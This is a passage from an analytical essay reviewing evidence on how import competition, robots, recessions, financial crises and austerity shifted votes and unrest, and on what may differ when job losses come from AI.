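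Imports also rise when Americans buy more. If a housing boom raises demand for furniture, Chinese furniture imports grow while American furniture makers are hiring, and the damage from Chinese competition looks smaller than it is. Autor and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure for each area from the growth of Chinese imports into eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. An American housing boom doesn't make Germans buy more Chinese furniture, so growth that appears everywhere probably has its cause in China. They also use job shares from 1990, before firms had reacted much to Chinese competition. Suppose the invented area had 7, 2 and 11 percent of its workers in the three industries then, and import growth elsewhere was equivalent to 10, 8 and 0.4 points. Its second figure is

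0.07 × 10 + 0.02 × 8 + 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.90.

Autor and colleagues use these figures to predict each area's actual shock, then estimate how the predicted shock relates to votes. This technique, called instrumental variables, gives misleading estimates if something else hit the same industries in all of these countries at once, as automation may well have.

Critics dispute how many jobs the China shock eliminated. According to an article from the think tank AEI, the estimated effect tends to fall by more than half once researchers fix problems in the original analyses. This matters to a forecaster estimating how many votes move per lost job. Suppose one point of import shock eliminates 1 percent of an area's jobs and moves 1.7 points of the vote. If the true job loss is half as large, the vote shift per lost job doubles, because the measured vote shift stays the same.

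### American elections

Autor and colleagues report most of their results as the difference between an area at the 75th percentile of the import shock and one at the 25th. For congressional districts, the shock differs by 0.49 points between the two. From 2002 to 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House rose about 12 points more in the harder-hit district, with a standard error of about 6.

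The Republican share of the vote did not rise with it. The share fell by an estimated one point or so for each point of shock, with a standard error of 6, so the true effect could easily be zero or positive. Autor and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at where the votes moved. Republicans seem to have gained in competitive districts and lost ground in safe ones, though none of these separate estimates is precise. A few extra points can decide a competitive seat, as in Hall's calculation for the presidency, but not a safe one.

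The most conservative Republicans made most of the gains, and moderate Democrats suffered most of the losses. In majority-white counties, import competition helped conservative Republicans. Where non-Hispanic whites were less than half of the voting-age population, by 2016 it had raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by about 21 percentage points and lowered a moderate Democrat's by the same amount. That result comes from only 281 of the 3,772 geographic units, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the sample this way raises the risk of a false positive. Republicans gained overall because majority-white districts are far more common.

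The shock also increased mobilization. Turnout among registered voters rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the harder-hit district between 2002 and 2010. Donations from liberal donors rose by about 35 percent more and those from conservative donors by about 23 percent more, while donations from moderates did not clearly change.

In presidential elections, each point of import shock raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by 1.59 points between 2000 and 2008 (standard error 0.85) and by 1.71 points between 2000 and 2016 (standard error 0.90). If these estimates are right, harder-hit counties had made almost all of this shift by 2008, before Donald Trump ran. The estimates are only marginally significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

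*Winners and Losers in International Trade* (Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth, 2016) finds a different kind of response, in support for the president's party, whichever party that is. The president's party lost votes in counties with many low-skilled manufacturing workers and gained them in counties with many skilled jobs producing tradable goods and services. The losses were largest in swing states where trade competition was increasing, which gives presidents a reason to protect low-skilled manufacturing jobs. Nationally, the study also found that the incumbent party's vote falls as imports grow and rises as exports grow.

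Anti-incumbent voting alone cannot explain the presidential results that Autor and colleagues found. Republicans held the White House in 2008, so harder-hit counties should have moved toward the Democrats between 2000 and 2008, but they moved toward the Republicans. Yi Che and co-authors, whose work Autor and colleagues discuss, found that Democrats gained in House elections in counties that faced more Chinese competition. The presidential shift toward Republicans also differs from the issue ownership that Park and Reeves found, in which rising unemployment helps Democrats. A forecaster who knows that a shock will move votes still has to work out which party it will help.

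### Brexit and western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Regions hit harder by Chinese imports over three decades voted more strongly to leave. The Leave vote was not associated with the number of immigrants in a region or with recent arrivals, except for immigrants from the countries that had joined the EU most recently. People responded to the state of their region's economy whatever their own situation, which is a regional version of sociotropic voting.

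The size of the shock was only loosely related to the vote. According to an LSE blog post on the research, the shock was smallest in Camden and the City of London (0.06) and largest in Leicester (0.75). About three-quarters of voters in Camden and the City chose to remain, but so did a narrow majority in Leicester.

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), Colantone and Stanig studied 76 legislative elections in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007, when China's share of manufacturing imports rose from about 1 to about 7 percent. They used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the part of this rise caused by changes within China. Harder-hit districts moved to the right and gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties. In survey data, they found similar effects among service and public-sector workers, whose jobs Chinese goods did not threaten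 directly.

### Robots

The robot measure has the same form. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) multiplied each industry's share of local jobs in 2011 by the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry from 2011 to 2015, and added up the results. They compared this measure with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties.

Without controls, one more robot per thousand workers is associated with a gain of 2.0 points for Trump. Controlling for population, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states reduces the gain to 0.5 points (standard error 0.24). Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.3 points (standard error 0.38), which uses job shares from 1980 to isolate the effect of robots. A check using robot adoption in European countries gives 6.8 points, but its standard error of 5.9 makes it too imprecise to be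 useful.

The United States has roughly as many voters as workers, so the preferred estimate implies that each added robot moved about a dozen votes. That is more people than a robot displaces directly. Either the effect spread through communities, as the British results suggest it can, or the estimate also picks up some other change in the places that adopted robots. Frey and colleagues also point out that Trump hardly mentioned technology in the campaign, so if robots did produce these votes, they went to a candidate who blamed job losses on other things.

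County data cannot show which people changed their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, instead estimated the risk to each survey respondent. They predicted which occupations each person would probably have had before automation, because a former machine operator who now works in a shop would appear safe if judged by their current job. They then combined these predictions with scores for how easily machines can do each occupation and with the pace of robot adoption in the country.

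In an invented example, a man's background gives him a 30 percent chance of being a machine operator (score 0.8), a 50 percent chance of being a driver (0.4) and a 20 percent chance of being a clerk (0.5). His average score, weighted by those chances, is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.54. If his country adds two robots per thousand workers, his vulnerability is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08. A woman whose background makes her most likely to be a teacher might have an average score of 0.2 and a vulnerability of 0.4 in the same year.

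More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues allowed for hostility to immigrants, cultural conservatism and globalization. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and his co-authors found that vulnerable people also judged the economy more harshly, were less satisfied with their government and felt less able to influence politics. Feeling less able to influence politics might reduce some kinds of mobilization, and so might a decline in union membership. Anelli and co-authors found such a decline in European regions with more robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members.

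### The counterfactuals for 2016

Both groups of researchers asked whether the shock they studied had elected Trump. *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure* by Autor, Dorn and colleagues multiplies each county's import shock by 1.67 points of the vote per point of shock, then reduces the result by 10, 25 or 50 percent to represent smaller import growth. In the estimate with import growth half as large, Hillary Clinton wins Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. Frey and colleagues do the same with robots, and Clinton wins the same three states if the growth in robots is 95 percent smaller.

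The calculations are linear, so it is easy to find how much smaller each shock would have had to be to change the winner in each state. The table uses the vote margins from Frey and colleagues for both shocks.

| State | Trump's margin (votes) | Reduction in Chinese import growth needed | Reduction in robot growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 6% | 5% |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 17% | 70% |
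| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22% | 94% |

The figure for Pennsylvania would be 36 percent with the margin of 73,224 votes that Autor and colleagues used in their note. These percentages are thresholds only in the sense that the winner changes at them, and they are very uncertain. The slope of 1.67 has a standard error of 0.70, so its 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 3.0. At 0.3, Trump would have won Pennsylvania even if Chinese imports had not grown at all. With Frey and colleagues' slope of 0.5 in place of 1.3, Clinton would gain only Michigan and still lose.

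Baccini and Weymouth found that white voters punished incumbents for layoffs and others did not, and Clinton also wins the same three states in their simulation. All three studies can be right at once, because anything that moved half a point of the vote in those states could have changed the result. The counterfactuals therefore show how close the election was more than how strong any one shock was.

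Autor and colleagues stress that their exercise leaves out a lot, including the China shock's earlier effects on who sat in the House and perhaps on who won the Republican nomination.

### Looking for a threshold

Neither Autor and colleagues nor Frey and colleagues search for a threshold. Both fit a straight line across local areas, as Colantone and Stanig do for Europe, so their main estimates would average over any kink or jump.

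Frey and colleagues come closest to checking for a threshold. They sorted the counties into 30 equal groups by robot growth and plotted each group's average change in the vote against a straight line. The plot shows little about the most affected places. A quarter of the counties had growth above 0.99 robots per thousand workers, and the scale runs to 4, so seven or eight points cover three-quarters of the range. They also dropped the top 1, 2 and 5 percent of counties and found that the slope hardly changed. A steep response confined to the hardest-hit places would have made the slope fall, so this is some evidence against a threshold near the top, but the test would not reveal one near the middle.

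The data could support a proper test because they cover 722 commuting zones, compared with only 20 postwar presidential elections, but the test would miss most kinks. If the shocks were spread evenly over their range and the slope changed in the middle, the standard error of the change in slope would be four times that of a single slope. For the 2016 estimate of Autor and colleagues, that is 4 × 0.90, or 3.6. To meet Andrews's standard for a threshold found by searching the data, the slope would have to change by nearly three standard errors, or 10.6 points, which is six times the estimated slope.

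Frey and colleagues' data would allow a better test. With controls only for the labor market and population, the slope is 0.98 with a standard error of 0.14, so a change in slope of about 1.7 would be detectable. That would mean a slope close to zero in the less affected half of the range and about 1.8 in the other half. If the test found no kink, it would rule out one that sharp, but not a milder one.

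### From local differences to a national date

Even a well-estimated local threshold would not give the level of national job losses at which politics changes. Suppose that the change in the vote in area j is

ΔV_j = a + βS_j + γS + e_j,

where S_j is the area's own shock, S is the national average, and a and e_j cover everything else. The term γS is the response to the national shock by people everywhere, for example because they read about factory closures in other states. It is the same in every area, so comparing areas reveals β but not γ. The total national effect is (β + γ)S.

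In the note on the 2016 election, β is 1.67 and the average shock from 2000 to 2014 is 1.18 points, so the local part of the effect is 2.0 points of the vote. The total effect also depends on γ, the response to the national average shock. If γ is zero, the total is 2.0 points. If people in places without factories reacted just as strongly to the national average, γ is also 1.67 and the total is 3.9 points. If cheaper goods and new jobs elsewhere won votes for the other side, γ could be −1.67 and the total zero. County data would look the same in all three cases. The average county's Republican share fell by 0.7 points from 2000 to 2016, so everything apart from the local part must add up to −2.7 points, but nobody can say how much of that is the national response to China.

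The counterfactuals for 2016 depend on the same assumption. They treat a county with no factories as unaffected by the China shock, which fits poorly with the evidence that voters respond to more than what happens to their own jobs.

A sharp local threshold would also look gradual nationally. Suppose areas' job losses are uniformly distributed between zero and twice the national average of A percent, and the incumbent loses 4 points wherever losses exceed 2 percent of jobs. Once A exceeds 1, the share of areas past the threshold is 1 − 1/A.

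| Average job losses | Share of areas past the threshold | Incumbent's national loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| 3% | 67% | 2.7 points |
| 4% | 75% | 3.0 points |

The response in each area jumps, but the national response has only a kink, at average losses of 1 percent, and flattens out afterward. Besides the national total, a forecaster would need to know how the losses are spread across areas and which states and districts they reach first. The occupations that AI threatens are distributed differently across the country from factory work.

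### How long the effects took

Autor and colleagues estimate the effect of a fixed shock on successive elections. The shock is import growth from 2002 to 2010, or from 2000 to 2008 for the presidential vote. China joined the WTO in December 2001.

| Outcome | First election with an effect significant at the 10 percent level | Gap between harder-hit and less-hit areas |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from liberal donors | 2004 | 55% by 2016 |
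| Donations from conservative donors | 2008 | 26% by 2016, no longer significant |
| Fox News' share of the cable news audience | 2008, the first measured | 5 points by 2016 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2008, the first measured | 1 point by 2016 |
| Republican elected to the House | 2010 | 12 points by 2010 |

Campaign contributions shifted early, while the shock was still under way. Seats in Congress shifted nearly nine years after China joined the WTO, and the tariffs came later, in 2018. These estimates can't be used to calculate a typical delay, because they relate each election's results to the whole shock rather than to imports in a particular year.

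The effect on House seats was close to zero in 2004, 2006 and 2008 and large in 2010. This jump over time does not by itself show that the shock had to reach a certain size before it changed votes. Voters may have taken that long to respond, or local damage may have started to affect votes only when national conditions turned bad. In 2010 unemployment was above 9 percent, a Democrat was president, and the Tea Party, a movement of conservative activists, gave angry voters someone new to support. One episode cannot settle which explanation is right. If bad national conditions were the trigger, a forecaster should expect the places that AI hits hardest to shift their votes at the next recession or wave election.

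In Britain, the timing depended on the government's decision to hold a referendum. Chinese imports had been growing for nearly thirty years by then. Regional differences that had affected a few seats at general elections now affected a single national vote, which was decided by less than four points.

### Compensation

Colantone and Stanig argue that the Brexit vote reflected the lack of effective help for people who lost from trade. In their account of western Europe, governments after the Second World War offered generous welfare in return for support for open trade. As companies and capital became more mobile, governments found it harder to raise the taxes that funded this welfare, and voters stopped believing the promise. Nationalist parties then offered protection from imports instead of welfare, often along with lower taxes.

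This implies that compensation should reduce the political response, and an American study supports it. Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that job losses from foreign competition lost the president more votes than other job losses did. Between 2000 and 2004 this effect was smaller in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program of retraining and income support. But workers or their representatives have to apply for the program, so places with many approvals may also have stronger unions or more active officials, which could themselves affect votes. The comparison also covers only one president's re-election.

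Evidence on automation is less encouraging. In 2019 the political scientist Jane Gingrich found that workers in rich democracies were more likely to support right-wing populists if automation threatened their occupations, and that generous welfare spending did little to prevent this. She and Margalit may both be right, since they measured different things. Aid to workers whom the government recognizes as victims of a particular shock might protect the president's vote, while general welfare spending fails to keep people from supporting the populist right.

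Autor and colleagues report that areas hit harder by the China shock received more government transfers and still changed politically, so ordinary safety nets may not prevent a political reaction to job losses. They suggest that competition for public money may even have sharpened divisions between racial groups.

Governments may find it easier to pay for help when machines rather than imports cause job losses. Colantone pointed out in a Bocconi University article that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots are usually successful and could pay for redistribution. Governments might still not collect or spend the money.

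Compensation for displaced workers changes how many votes an incumbent loses when unemployment rises. If an incumbent would win 52 percent of the vote and loses one point for each point that unemployment rises, a two-point rise brings the incumbent down to 50 percent. If aid halves that loss, it takes a four-point rise. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of aid as well as the chance of job losses, and the two forecasts interact. A government that spends $50 billion a year on displaced workers early would meet the definition of a sharp policy shift used for Hall's forecast, and might prevent the vote swing.

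## Long downturns, extremist parties and protest

Import competition and robots shifted a few percentage points of the vote toward the nationalist right over a decade or more. National slumps can shift votes faster and can also set off protests. If these stronger responses have a threshold, it could be in the slump's depth, its length or the type of crisis that caused it.

### Elections between the wars

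Germany is the usual example, because the Nazis grew from a fringe party into the largest one as the Depression deepened. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) tested whether other countries followed the same pattern, using 171 elections in 28 mostly European countries between 1919 and 1939. Their main outcome is the vote share of fascist and similar parties that wanted to replace the political system. These parties won no votes in many elections, so the paper uses a Tobit model, a regression for outcomes that cannot fall below zero. The model compares each country with itself at other times.

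Growth over the three, four or five years before an election predicted the far-right vote, but growth over one or two years did not do so reliably. In countries where a fascist party already had some support, three-year growth that was one standard deviation lower (about 13 percentage points) went with a far-right vote share 1.75 points higher. In Germany, three-year growth fell from 18 percent in 1928 to −16 percent in 1932, which by this estimate accounts for 4.7 points of the far right's 40-point gain.

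De Bromhead and colleagues conclude that societies can usually withstand even a large one-off shock, but that some voters turn to extremists when bad news continues. However, their measure, growth over three years, can't fully separate how long a downturn lasts from how deep it is. An economy that shrinks by 12 percent in one year and then stays flat for two has the same three-year growth as one that shrinks by about 4 percent a year.

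They also tested whether the response is curved by adding the square of growth to the equation. The squared term was not significant in the full sample. It was significant but negative when they left out German elections and any election within three years of another. A negative term means each further point of contraction adds fewer votes than the one before, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce. Separate slopes for growth and contraction gave inconclusive results.

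A country's history mattered more than whether its slump reached a particular depth. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the effect of growth was about 86 percent smaller. After 1929, the fascist vote rose by an average of 7.5 points where fascists already sat in parliament and 1.3 points where they did not. High barriers to entering parliament also reduced extremists' seats. These results suggest a weaker response in the United States, which is an old democracy with few openings for small parties. But a movement can enter through a major party's primaries, as the Tea Party did.

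### Financial crises and other recessions

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares types of crisis, using 827 elections in 20 rich democracies from 1870 to 2014 matched with about 100 banking crises. Its far-right figures begin in 1919 and include populist parties such as the UK Independence Party, and these populist parties account for most of the far right's gains since the Second World War. The far right won about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after.

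Banking crises usually bring recessions, and the recessions alone could explain the gain. Funke and colleagues therefore compared financial recessions with ordinary ones, and with deep slumps that had no banking crisis but in which income per head fell faster than in the average financial recession. The table shows the change in the far-right vote five years after the downturn began, with standard errors in parentheses. The figures are roughly percentages of the earlier vote, so a gain of 33 would take the far right from 6 percent of the vote to about 8.

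| Period | Financial recession | Ordinary recession | Deep slump without a banking crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014 | 33 (9) | 8 (4) | 12 (12) |
| 1919–1938 | 38 (10) | 22 (4) | 26 (7) |
| 1950–2014 | 36 (7) | 9 (5) | 29 (25) |

Far-right gains after financial recessions clearly differ from those after ordinary recessions in the full sample and since 1950, but not between the wars. The difference between financial recessions and other deep slumps is much less certain. By the fourth year, the far right had gained 28 percent after financial recessions and nothing after other deep slumps, a significant difference. By the fifth year the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.15), and in the sample since 1950 it almost disappeared (p = 0.80). In that postwar sample, the estimate for deep slumps rises from 5 percent in the fourth year to 29 percent in the fifth. A handful of elections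 could have caused this rise, because the far-right share changes only when a country votes.

So the type of crisis predicts votes for extremist parties less well than Funke and colleagues suggest. It predicts support for the government somewhat better. Three years into a postwar financial recession, the governing parties' vote had fallen by about 7 percent, whereas in other deep slumps it had risen by about 9 percent. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a slump that follows an oil shock or a war, but blame a banking crisis on policy failure and favoritism, and that bailouts add to their anger. If they are right, support for the government depends on how the public explains a slump as well as on its size.

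Street protest also increased after financial crises. The average number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations per country rose from about 1.2 a year to nearly 3. The political effects mostly faded within ten years, and the far-right gain was indistinguishable from zero after the eighth year.

### Europe after 2008

Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017), in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism*, studied unemployment directly, using 1,030 election results from 225 regions in 26 European countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared each region with itself over time. Each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the vote share of populist parties.

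To isolate the effect of the crisis, Algan and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as the studies of import competition did. Their instrument was construction's share of each region's economy before 2008, since regions that depended more on construction lost more jobs when the boom ended. They estimate that each one-point rise in unemployment adds 2 to 4 points to the combined vote for anti-establishment parties. They acknowledge that the instrument is imperfect, because regions do not specialize in construction at random.

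They then removed the worst-hit regions to see whether the link depended on them. Without the top tenth, where unemployment had risen by more than 8.5 points, the link was weaker but still significant. Without the top quarter, it fell to about half a point of the vote per point of unemployment and was no longer significant. Algan and colleagues conclude that it takes a severe crisis to increase support for these parties.

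A kink would produce this pattern, but a straight line could too. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.36 for the smaller estimate, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2 and includes the original slope of one. The worst-hit regions were also mostly in southern Europe, where voters faced bailouts and budget cuts as well as job losses. If there is a kink, these results don't show where it is.

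The rise in unemployment predicted the vote in these elections and in the Brexit referendum, but the level of unemployment did not. This favors a threshold based on the increase from a starting level, as in the rewritten version of Hall's forecast, over a fixed level such as the 7 percent found for presidential approval.

The response may also change direction. Matakos and Xefteris (2020), in *Economic insecurity and political stability*, studied 1960 to 2007 and found that, outside periods of turmoil, higher unemployment raised support for parties with a serious chance of governing. Esteban Casanelles (2023), in *The Effects of Economic Shocks on New Party Emergence*, found that especially severe recessions lead voters to skip the established opposition and support new parties, which bear no responsibility for the slump. Mild hardship might therefore strengthen the established parties and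 severe hardship weaken them. A straight line fitted to mild recessions would then wrongly predict that a severe one also strengthens them. Neither result gives the unemployment rate at which the effect reverses.

### Spending cuts and unrest

A government's reaction to a slump can itself cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* covers 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It measures unrest by adding up the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported.

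In years when government spending rose, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents, and moderate cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 incidents when cuts exceeded 3 percent of GDP and about 4 when they reached 5 percent or more. Incidents seem to become more frequent once cuts pass about 3 percent of GDP, but they are spread so unevenly that a few turbulent years can raise the average of a small group. Italy had 38 in 1947 alone.

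Their regressions fit a straight line, so they do not test for a threshold. A spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP adds 0.16 incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.72. Tax increases had little effect. The link with spending cuts remained after they controlled for economic growth, and when they used only the part of the cuts predicted by neighboring countries' earlier cuts. In one calculation, raising the spending cut from 1 to 10 percent of GDP added 0.9 incidents per 10 million people, while deepening an economic contraction from 2 to 10 percent added about 0.17.

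The 2020 version finds the link only in democracies, whereas the earlier version, *Austerity and anarchy* by Ponticelli and Voth (2011), describes broadly similar responses in democracies and autocracies. The 2011 version also reports that governments quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest, which is evidence that protest can change policy.

A forecaster should therefore watch budgets as well as unemployment. The same number of lost jobs could lead to more protest if legislators respond with spending cuts than if they respond with aid. This difference may not show up in election results. Ponticelli and Voth cite research in which governments usually did not lose votes after austerity, so anger over cuts can lead to protests without changing who governs.

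### Whether the unemployed vote

Americans who lost their jobs tended to vote less, rather than turn out in greater numbers to punish the government. The political scientists Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes examined the 20 American national elections from 1974 to 2014, using a government survey that averaged about 112,000 interviews per election. Losing a job significantly reduced turnout in 18 of the 20. The reduction was about 7 percentage points both in 1982, when unemployment was at its highest, and in 2000, when it was at its lowest.

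The elections differed in whether turnout recovered after people lost their jobs. In 1982, someone who had been out of work for about three months was 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than someone who had just lost a job. In 2000, the difference was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. With three exceptions, this recovery appeared only in elections with unemployment above 5.7 percent, and in all of them.

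The 5.7 percent figure marks where the estimates became statistically significant, which is not necessarily a threshold in the effect itself. Surveys reach more unemployed people when unemployment is high, so an effect of the same size is easier to detect in those years. A better test, which pools all 20 elections, shows that the recovery strengthens as unemployment rises, but it assumes a linear relationship. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) describes a similar pattern across states. It compares people who lost jobs in the four weeks before an election with people who lost them in the four weeks after. Job loss reduced turnout in states with low unemployment and raised it in states with high unemployment.

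Barry Burden, who wrote *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) with Amber Wichowsky, thinks that unemployment raises turnout once it is common enough to seem "a communal concern rather than an individual predicament" (quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trump Has a Gut Feeling About What Covid-19 Means for 2020*). Aytaç, Rau and Stokes attribute the higher turnout to campaigns, in which challengers talk about jobs when unemployment is high and blame the incumbent for it, turning the self-blame of the unemployed into anger.

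They tested both ideas on about 750 unemployed Americans in October 2016. Some read about a woman who was struggling to find work, others read the same story plus a passage that blamed politicians, and the rest read neither. The story alone reduced guilt but didn't make people more willing to vote. The added passage made its readers angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or by half a point among people who had not voted in 2012. It had no effect on 810 people with jobs in an earlier pilot. Stated intentions are a weak guide to turnout, but the experiment suggests that widespread job loss is not enough to get unemployed people to vote, and that someone also has to tell them who is to blame.

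The direct effect on national turnout is small. If unemployment rises by two points and each newly unemployed person is 7 points less likely to vote, turnout in the labor force falls by 0.14 points. In the European regions that Algan and colleagues studied, turnout fell by about half a point for each point of unemployment, so many people who still had jobs probably stayed home too. Charles and Stephens, in *Employment, Wages, and Voter Turnout*, found that rising employment and wages lower turnout in elections for governor but not for president, perhaps because people with less free time still hear plenty about a presidential race.

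### Why the date of mass action is hard to foresee

Even if hardship reliably produced discontent, protest would still depend on how people react to each other, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined a riot before that person joins, not the level of an economic indicator.

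Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join because everyone else would need at least two rioters.

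The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. Yet everyone riots in the first crowd and only one person riots in the second. If the economy worsened and lowered every threshold in the second crowd by one, everybody there would riot too. The response to hardship would then be a sudden jump, and the point at which it happened would depend on one person's threshold.

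The uncertainty is just as great when the thresholds are random. Suppose each of the 100 people independently has a threshold between 0 and 99, with every value equally likely. The chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, so that no riot starts, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. The chance of exactly one rioter is 0.98⁹⁹, or 14 percent. For everyone to join, at least one person must have a threshold of 0, at least two a threshold of 1 or less, and so on. The chance of that is 101⁹⁹ / 100¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 percent. A forecaster who knew exactly how thresholds were distributed could calculate these odds but could not predict which crowds would riot. A country is much larger than this crowd, but protests often start in groups of about this size.

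In practice nobody knows the distribution either, because people hide their discontent. The economist Timur Kuran made this argument in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and applied it to the fall of communism in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who privately oppose a government may support it in public to avoid punishment or disapproval, and each will drop the pretense once enough others have. A small event can persuade a few people to speak up, and their example persuades more, so a government that looked secure can lose its public support in weeks. In a poll a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

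Kuran's argument applies less to democracies, where people can criticize the government safely and vote in secret. It may still apply to workers who worry about AI but keep quiet at work because their employer is enthusiastic about it. Anonymous polls would measure some of this worry, but not how many colleagues each worker would need to see protesting before joining in.

### How well forecasters have predicted unrest

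In *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021), Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo of the International Monetary Fund trained a machine-learning model on data for 125 countries from 1996 to 2020. The model uses more than 340 indicators to estimate the chance of unrest in the following year, and its forecasts were right about two-thirds of the time. The strongest predictors included earlier unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. The model will probably have most trouble predicting the first outbreak in a country with no recent unrest, because it relies partly on earlier unrest.

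A model that is right two-thirds of the time can still give mostly false warnings. Suppose its accuracy is the same in troubled and quiet years, and that unrest follows in one year out of ten. Among 1,000 country-years, 100 are followed by unrest, and the model flags 67 of them. It also flags 300 of the 900 quiet ones, so only 67 of its 367 warnings, or 18 percent, are correct.

Such warnings still have some value. In this example, a warning raises the chance of unrest from 10 to 18 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 5 percent. These changes are modest and apply to a whole year, so they support a probability of unrest during that year but not a prediction of its date. A forecaster who gives 18 percent after every warning would score well over many countries but could say very little about any one of them.

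Forecasters get more warning of organized mobilization than of a riot. In most states that allow citizens to put measures on the ballot, organizers must file the text, collect signatures and meet a deadline months before the vote. A forecaster can follow these steps and adjust the probability along the way.

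## What differs when the job losses come from AI

The estimates so far come from recessions, inflation, import competition and industrial robots. A forecaster who applies one of them to AI makes five assumptions: output and jobs fall together, lost jobs show up in the unemployment rate, similar people in similar places lose their jobs, voters blame similar culprits, and the political reaction comes after the losses. All five may be wrong for AI, but some would change a forecast much more than others if they were wrong.

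### Growth without jobs

In an ordinary recession, output, incomes and employment shrink at about the same time. AI could instead let companies produce more with fewer people, and there are already signs of this in office work. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) describes a group of industries that Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, calls the white-collar core. These industries produce more than 40 percent of American GDP with 20 percent of the workers. Since November 2022, their output has kept growing while their employment has fallen by 1.9 percent, and employment in the rest of the private sector has grown by 4.1 percent.

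This matters because old data can't easily separate the effect of growth from the effect of jobs. Suppose the incumbent's loss is

L = bu − gy,

where u is the rise in unemployment and y is how far GDP growth is above normal, both in percentage points. In past downturns, each point of lost growth came with roughly half a point of extra unemployment, a rule of thumb called Okun's law. If u always equals −0.5y, then L = −(0.5b + g)y, and a researcher can measure only the sum 0.5b + g.

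In the European elections that Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck studied, that sum was 0.74. The past results fit equally well whether voters respond only to jobs (b is 1.48 and g is zero) or only to growth (b is zero and g is 0.74). But if AI raises unemployment by two points while growth runs one point above normal, the incumbent loses 3.0 points of the vote in the first case and gains 0.7 in the second.

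Growth and unemployment never move in perfect step, so real data can help a little in separating their effects. Income growth predicts presidential votes in Hibbs's model, but unemployment predicts poll ratings. If Hibbs is right, a boom without jobs could help the incumbent, provided the extra income reaches most households. Riaño and Trebbi's finding about real wages suggests that a boom in profits alone would not help.

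### Jobs that employers never fill

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. If white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that employers are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off.

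The size of the gap depends on which growth trend is extended. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon had earlier extended the faster 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 percent a year and found a gap of about 3 million jobs. Levanon thought that even a generous discount would leave a gap of 2 million, still more than the institute's later figure.

Whether AI caused the gap is also uncertain. The best evidence that it did comes from entry-level hiring. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, because employment in the white-collar core peaked in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, too early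 for AI to have started the decline.

Other data look less alarming. Fortune (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC counted about 11 million early-career job postings worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018. In the occupations most exposed to AI, growth was concentrated in entry-level roles that call for judgment. These figures are weak evidence about hiring, because postings can also rise when more employers advertise online. But they do suggest that AI is changing which beginners get hired as well as how many.

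Any forecast that uses the unemployment rate can miss the effects of reduced hiring, because the rate counts only people without work who have recently looked for it. The rate leaves out a student who stays in college because no one is hiring and a clerk who retires early. In their review *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) cite an American study in which six out of ten workers displaced by robots left the labor force.

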